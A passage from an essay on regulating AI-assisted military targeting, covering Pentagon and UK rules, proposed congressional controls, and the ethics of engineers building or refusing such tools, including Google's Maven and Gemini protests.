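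Britain regulates military AI through internal policy. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive covers AI across the department, including software that only gives advice. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the start, each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, and the riskiest projects need approval at the top of the ministry or from ministers. These rules cover far more software than the American directive on autonomy. But the ministry enforces them itself, and officers must work out what its standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" requires in each case.

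### Closing the gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the American directive, 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Maven is not a weapon, so it needs no such approval, even though it can influence thousands of strikes.

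In the 2027 defence bill, both chambers of Congress have drafted ways to close this gap. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Section 1524 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. This includes planning, developing targets and choosing weapons, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine it would be a "big change".

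The Senate committee's version puts more of the requirements into the law itself. It draws on several senators' bills, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. The Pentagon would have to sort AI systems into two risk tiers that require different levels of human judgement, test the systems in realistic conditions and train staff to question and override their output. According to Liang, systems would also have to record "target selection data and logic", and a central repository would track failures and near misses.

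In mid-October, the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). No final law had been found by early December. A law would be more durable than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. It would also narrow what suppliers allow under "any lawful use" clauses, because those clauses allow only what is legal.

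None of the bills sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Training officers to override the software will not help much if they have 20 seconds for each target and no other evidence to check the recommendation against.

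Better tests could reduce the number of mistakes that reach that officer. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if they made errors no more often than trained people. An early version of Maven would have failed such a test, because it was worse than human analysts at recognising tanks, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. But a test on tanks would not show whether the software could recognise a school. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closer to testing that, because it would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.

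The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 covers every strike, with or without AI. It called for measures against cognitive bias, a common system for recording civilian harm, and teams to challenge planners' assumptions about a target. The policies remain formally in force, but Just Security finds that the resources for them have fallen drastically since early 2025, as shown by the staff cuts before the Minab strike. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would legally require a civilian-harm office. None of the Senate bills systematically requires the military to assess, before deploying an AI system, the harm it might do to civilians.

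Officers often resist such rules. Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*) that after 36 years in uniform he understands the instinct to say "leave us alone we know how to do this", but he now thinks some legislation is necessary. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

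### A log for every strike

A log would address the military's failure to record where it uses AI. But in June 2026, according to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn statement that Grok had contributed to Maven work behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The officer gave the statement in a lawsuit against xAI, which makes Grok. If the department can connect a model to those targets for a court, it should be able to do so for an investigator.

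The log would need to record the age of the data, the software version, the threshold, any warnings, and how long the officer spent on the target. Investigators could not fully explain from it why a model ranked one building above another because, as Clark points out, it is almost impossible to understand how such systems reach a decision. They could still see what the officer knew when approving the strike.

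The military can object that a stolen log would reveal informants and show an enemy what American satellites can't see. That is a good reason to keep individual entries secret, but the Pentagon could still show them to inspectors with security clearances and publish totals. The objection that keeping a log would slow the work is weaker, since the software can record most of the information automatically.

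### An expiry date on target data

An expiry date on target records would address the failure in Minab, where the record of a building was years out of date. After that date, staff could not put the site on a strike list until someone rechecked it. The period would depend on the target. Klare lists about 1,450 industrial sites and 1,500 air-defence targets among those the United States hit in Iran. Information about a factory may stay accurate for a year or more, while a mobile missile battery can leave within minutes.

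In peacetime the work would be manageable. A military that had 10,000 fixed sites on file and had to check each one every two years would make 5,000 checks a year, or 20 per working day. If each check took an hour, three analysts could do them.

An expiry date alone would not have saved the school, because staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. Each check would need a new picture to compare with older ones. Since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, the software would also have to block an expired target until a named senior officer accepted the risk.

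Commanders would object that clouds or air defences can prevent them from getting a new picture, and that an enemy could benefit if valid targets expired just before a war. The senior officer's override covers urgent cases. If officers used it for hundreds of targets on the first day, the log would at least record this.

### Audits by outsiders

An independent audit would address the problem that militaries and suppliers check their own work, as the Israeli military reportedly did with Lavender.

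Auditors could examine a random sample of strikes instead of every one. If they checked 300 of the 13,000 in Iran and found that 10 per cent had hit the wrong kind of target, the true share would probably lie between about 7 and 13 per cent. They would also need to sample the recommendations that officers rejected, to find out whether people were catching the software's mistakes.

The 2026 defence act already requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. But assessing the model alone would have missed the old record in Minab and the staff who trusted Maven to catch it. The Senate bill would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang.

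An audit after a strike doesn't slow the strike down, so the main objection to auditing is secrecy. Inspectors general and Congress's own investigators already handle classified files. The independence of inspectors general is less secure, since President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. An auditor who reported to Congress would be harder for the administration to remove.

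### A pause after grave civilian harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Brian Hudson, 2026) proposes a mandatory pause to keep a military from repeating an error while it is still investigating the first one. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in comparable missions and lead to an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson compares the rule to software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. The Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or compliance with the law.

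The objection about speed is serious here. By Hudson's account, Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so a suspension on the second day of the war would have disrupted nearly the whole campaign. Some of the delayed strikes would have been on launchers that were firing missiles at cities. Staff working by hand might also have made more mistakes. An enemy could try to trigger a pause by inventing deaths or moving civilians close to a target.

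The American military accepts long pauses when its own people die. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight airmen, the military grounded the whole fleet for three months. But it had other aircraft to use in the meantime, and commanders would need a similar substitute if Maven were paused.

A pause could also leave the cause of the error uncorrected. Suspending Maven after Minab would have left the wrong record in the database, where planners working without Maven could still have used it. A narrower rule would stop strikes on the same type of target until staff had rechecked the data. After Minab, that rule would have stopped strikes on fixed sites with old records but allowed strikes on launchers that crews could see firing.

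## Should engineers refuse this work?

An engineer who improves a target-selection tool is very unlikely to be taken to court over a strike, and government rules mostly bind the military that uses the tool. Whether to refuse the work is therefore largely a matter of conscience. The decision raises two separate questions: whether building such a tool is wrong, and whether refusing would protect anyone.

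### A refusal from 1947

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and anyone who spread knowledge of a new weapon made its use practically certain.

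One of his reasons was that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. That reason is weaker now, because air forces later used guided weapons to hit single buildings.

Wiener knew he could not stop the missile project, because the company could get the paper from the government. He called his refusal a protest "pro forma" and hoped it would make other scientists consider what they would do. In *Pure Science*, an article for a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) conceded that scientists who suppressed such work would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers.

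### Forge's case against designing weapons

John Forge, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, has turned Wiener's worry into a general argument. In his essay on Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle to defend the Soviet Union and was distressed in old age to see it used against peaceful people, Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, sets out most of its parts. With his later writing, it runs as follows:

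1. Weapons research produces designs, and the main purpose of a weapon is to harm, so these designs are means to harm.
2. It is wrong to harm people without justification, and wrong to knowingly provide the means to do so. The only justification is that the harm prevents at least as much harm as it causes.
3. Whether a weapon's use meets that test depends on who uses it, against whom and why.
4. A design outlasts the situation it was made for, and other people can copy it, so its designer cannot know how they will use it.
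5. The designer therefore never has good enough reason to think the work is justified, and should not do it.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. Many people accept the first three and still design weapons, because they trust the army they work for. Forge answers that their trust can't extend to every later army that uses the design. He thinks the Soviet Union was right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, but Soviet forces used tanks of the same design to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

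Forge's argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he says a designer needs good reason to believe that a weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He then objects that nobody can be sure a weapon will have only justified uses, which is a much stricter test. A design that saved 1,000 people in one war and killed 100 in a later, unjust one would pass the first test and fail the second. Forge can reply that nobody knows these numbers in advance, but a designer usually knows something about the customer's record, and people often have to act on rough estimates.

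Forge's view of weapons research has become stricter over time. Forge (2004), in *The Morality of weapons research*, allowed exceptions if there was "a strong assurance" that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he suggested that scientists might design weapons under an immediate threat if they kept the patent, licensed it to the state and had the weapons destroyed afterwards, though he admitted that this might be utopian. By 2021 he had concluded that a moral person should never do weapons research.

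Forge's argument covers target-selection tools because he counts the command and control software that weapons need as a product of weapons research. General-purpose software is a harder case. Forge holds designers responsible for what they designed a thing to do, so he does not blame a truck's designer when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. By that test, Joseph Redmon's published object detector is closer to the truck, while a program that ranks buildings for an air force is closer to a rifle, which is designed to harm. A general language model starts out like the truck. But once a company agrees to let a military use it for targeting, engineers who improve it for that customer knowingly provide a means to harm.

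### Can a country wait until it is attacked?

States have a right to defend themselves, and to do so they need weapons designed in advance. The Pentagon started Project Maven five years before American staff used it to find Russian equipment in Ukraine. Forge once suggested that engineers wait for an immediate threat. If Maven's engineers had done so, the software would have arrived too late.

*The Case Against Weapons Research* (Forge, 2014) argues that defence and deterrence can justify making weapons but not designing them, because a design's harms continue into the future "in unknowable ways". But Soviet factories could make T-34s only because engineers had already designed them. If it was right to make the tanks, it is odd to say that the engineers should have refused to design them.

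Forge also denies that engineers can avoid the problem by designing only defensive weapons. A country that plans to attack first can use a missile shield to stop the few missiles its victim fires back. He adds that if everyone gave up designing weapons, nobody would need new ones for defence. This argument doesn't help a country whose neighbour keeps designing them.

Jai Galliott, Forge's opponent in the 2021 debate, thinks people with the skill to prevent harm have a duty to use it. He warns that if responsible engineers withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take over the work. Forge replies that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so an engineer who refuses is not to blame for what happens next.

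A further objection to this reply is that refusal also has unforeseeable effects. If ignorance of the future counts against designing a weapon, it seems to count equally against leaving an ally without one. Forge avoids this objection only by treating harm that people cause differently from harm that they fail to prevent. Most people see a difference, but few would give it as much weight as Forge does. Almost everyone would blame someone who walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond, even though that person only failed to prevent a harm.

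Engineers who refused to work on Maven have been blamed for civilian deaths. According to Kraus, after the American missile strike in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The evidence for this claim is thin. The military had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber, and software that labels people and vehicles would not have shown who was driving the car.

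### Norden's bombsight

The most attractive reason to do the work is that better tools may spare lives. Galliott suggests that a weapon could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike, or carry the locations of schools and hospitals to avoid them. The leaders of Clarifai, the startup that built some of Maven's early recognition software, took part with a similar hope, even though several of their staff were uncomfortable with the project. Katrina Manson said on Democracy Now! that the leaders told her Drew Cukor, the colonel in charge, had convinced them that greater precision would lead to better results on the battlefield.

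Forge responds with the example of a bridge near a hospital. An attacker who wants to destroy the bridge and spare the hospital should use a guided bomb, but so should one who wants to destroy the hospital. The air raids on Yemen and Syria show that this is a real concern. However, Forge's example proves only that accuracy does not guarantee restraint. It does not prove that accurate weapons kill more people than they save.

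Carl Norden had the same hope long before the builders of the Paveway guided bomb did. His bombsight, which American bombers used in the Second World War, was a mechanical calculator that adjusted for wind, air density and the aircraft's speed, and steered the aircraft on its final run to the target. *The enigma of the Norden Bombsight* (Kratzer, 2012) reports a talk in which the journalist Malcolm Gladwell said that Norden was a committed Christian and wanted crews to bomb only what they needed to.

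The Norden bombsight was far less accurate in combat than advertised. Smoke or fog could hide the target. In the October 1943 raid on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, only one bomb in ten fell within 500 feet of its target, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. The Americans lost 60 bombers and 600 airmen and had to attack again. Gladwell said that the Allies dropped 85,000 bombs on the Leuna chemical works in 22 missions and that nine in ten missed the 757-acre site.

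In August 1945 the crew of the *Enola Gay* aimed the Hiroshima bomb with a Norden sight. They missed by 800 feet, but the bomb was so powerful that the miss made no difference. According to Gladwell, nobody told Norden that his sight had been used over Hiroshima.

The story supports Forge's claim that designers can't foresee how people will use their work, since nobody designing a bombsight in the 1930s could have planned for an atomic bomb. But it is weak evidence that Norden should have refused. The crew missed their target by 800 feet and still destroyed Hiroshima, so they would probably have destroyed it without his bombsight.

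Forge does not show that all weapons work is wrong. His milder position from 2004, that engineers need a strong assurance of just use, is harder to answer, at least for target-selection tools. An engineer whose company has accepted an "any lawful use" clause for a classified network is far from having that assurance, because the engineer can't see how officers use the tool and usually can't withdraw it. No military has published evidence that such tools have reduced civilian harm overall, so the engineer can't rely on that either.

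### "Someone else will build it"

Engineers who doubt the work is right often hear that refusing is pointless. Google's part in Project Maven is the best-known test of this argument. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google "should not be in the business of war". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the final number at roughly 4,000. At least a dozen resigned, according to AI News (2019). Google decided not to renew the Maven contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

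Work on Maven continued after the 2018 protest. Google's software supported Maven's operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the software until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon also supplied recognition software. Maven had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, so any delay from the protest was probably short.

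Palantir built Maven's platform, not the recognition software that Google had worked on, although people often say that it replaced Google. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had appeared to be winding down, and one member of the team told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Google's exit may have helped Palantir, but Cukor had used the company's software in Afghanistan since 2011 and might have chosen it anyway.

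Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven for the Pentagon, said he was pleased with what Google had delivered and blamed the dispute on a lack of openness. FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’* reports that he was glad the dispute had happened then and not on the verge of a war. At the same event, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said the decision to leave concerned one contract and not the company's willingness to work with the military.

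The protest had its clearest effect on Google itself. The company kept its ban on weapons work for almost seven years, then removed it in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), saying that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google also lost some of the Pentagon's trust because of the protest. In March 2026, officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018, according to a New York Times report quoted in Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

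The replacement argument was mostly right as a prediction about Maven, but it is much weaker as an excuse. If "someone else will build it" excused one engineer, it would excuse every engineer on the team, even though the tool exists only because they built it together. The excuse fails for the same reason it did in the Dutch case over F-35 parts.

It also matters who replaces an engineer who refuses. Kraus recounts that one applicant to the Maven team, asked why he wanted the job, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him a job. This is a single story, but it illustrates Galliott's concern that if everyone with scruples leaves, nobody may be left to object when a commander asks for a lower threshold.

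### Why the second protest failed

In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use the company's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees, including at least 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter asking him to refuse classified work. Google told staff that it worked with the military "proudly".

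Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why Google's staff had less power than in 2018. After years of layoffs, they were more afraid of losing their jobs. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google also faced competition from OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing them.

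The contract states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought these terms were more permissive than the published parts of OpenAI's contract. Unlike in 2018, the staff did not secure Google's withdrawal or a binding limit on how the models are used.

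### How much blame does a small part carry?

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a result when many people contribute to it. For a target-selection tool, one engineer may label pictures of trucks, another train the detector and a third design the screen. None of them could have produced a target list alone, and none approves strikes.

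Even a tiny contribution to harm can be wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly raises the current through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because each knows what they are doing together. Even if blame were divided equally, each of 500 engineers who built a tool that led to 100 wrongful deaths would still bear the blame for a fifth of a death.

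Unlike the torturers, who know exactly what their buttons do, engineers seldom know exactly what their work will do. Forge holds designers responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to believe that people would use their weapon in that conflict. He doesn't blame Paul Mauser, who designed a rifle in 1898, for the massacres that German death squads committed with it in the Second World War. By this test, an engineer who adapted Maven's software for Somalia in 2017 shares responsibility for wrongful killings there that depended on the software, but someone who had written a general image detector years earlier does not.

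Galliott thinks responsibility itself comes in degrees, a view that suits weapons designed by large teams, while Forge thinks only blame comes in degrees. In practice, they can agree that an engineer deserves more blame for knowing more, having more influence and working closer to the choice of targets.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, worked on saving electricity in power grids. She came to call her work "building the nice face of the devil" because it made the company look good, but her share of the blame is very small on any of these tests, since the work had nothing to do with targeting. Colleagues who improve Gemini contribute more directly. One of them told Nolan that many staff didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it. If so, the managers who kept quiet deserve some of the blame that those engineers would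 carry if they had known.

### Refuse, stay, bargain or speak out

| Course | What it can achieve | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Ends the engineer's own part and can delay a project | Being hard to replace, or acting with many others |
| Staying to shape the tool | Better labels, warnings and default settings | Managers who accept the changes and a customer who keeps them |
| Bargaining for conditions | Binding limits or independent checks | Leverage before the company signs |
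| Whistleblowing | Exposes a hidden use so that others can act | Evidence, and someone with the power to act on it |

Several people have left Google over the 2026 deal. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public and formally resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC, which spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had left or were leaving. There is no sign that their departures changed the contract.

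Staying makes most sense for an engineer who works on the tool itself. Someone chose to sort aircraft by time to strike, and someone could have made Maven compare old target records with recent pictures before the strike on the school in Minab. That check might have saved more people than any resignation. But an engineer who stays can keep hoping that the next improvement will make up for the harm, so it helps to decide in advance what would make them leave.

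Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to bargain. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but could not do without Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, whose members would privately advise Dean and Pichai on contracts. If managers overruled the body, all the company's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report.

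Dean publicly supported Anthropic in court, but Turner saw no sign that Dean threatened to resign over Google's own deal. Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, passed the proposal to two policy managers, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner left after Google signed. Dean left in August, but no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes other troubles at the laboratory at the time.

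Turner may have gained a few weeks. The New York Times reported that Google employees' support for Anthropic, which he helped organise, added to Pentagon officials' doubts about the company. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and bought from xAI, but thinks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held out together. Anthropic's refusal shows how little one supplier can achieve alone. A group of employees has a similar weakness, because a company can offer a few of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest may then back down.

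Whistleblowing has had the clearest success, since Microsoft cut off services to Unit 8200 only after intelligence sources spoke to journalists. But those sources worked for the customer, not Microsoft, and the company already had a rule it could enforce.

Liguori has spoken publicly about Google's cloud contract with Israel, although she had signed a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that in November 2026 a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees who criticise it. The contract has not changed, but others can now speak with less fear of a lawsuit.

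That promise covers criticism but not the disclosure of military secrets. An American engineer who learned of an unlawful strike from classified records could go to prison for giving those records to a newspaper. The lawful course is to report the strike to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress and depend on them to act.
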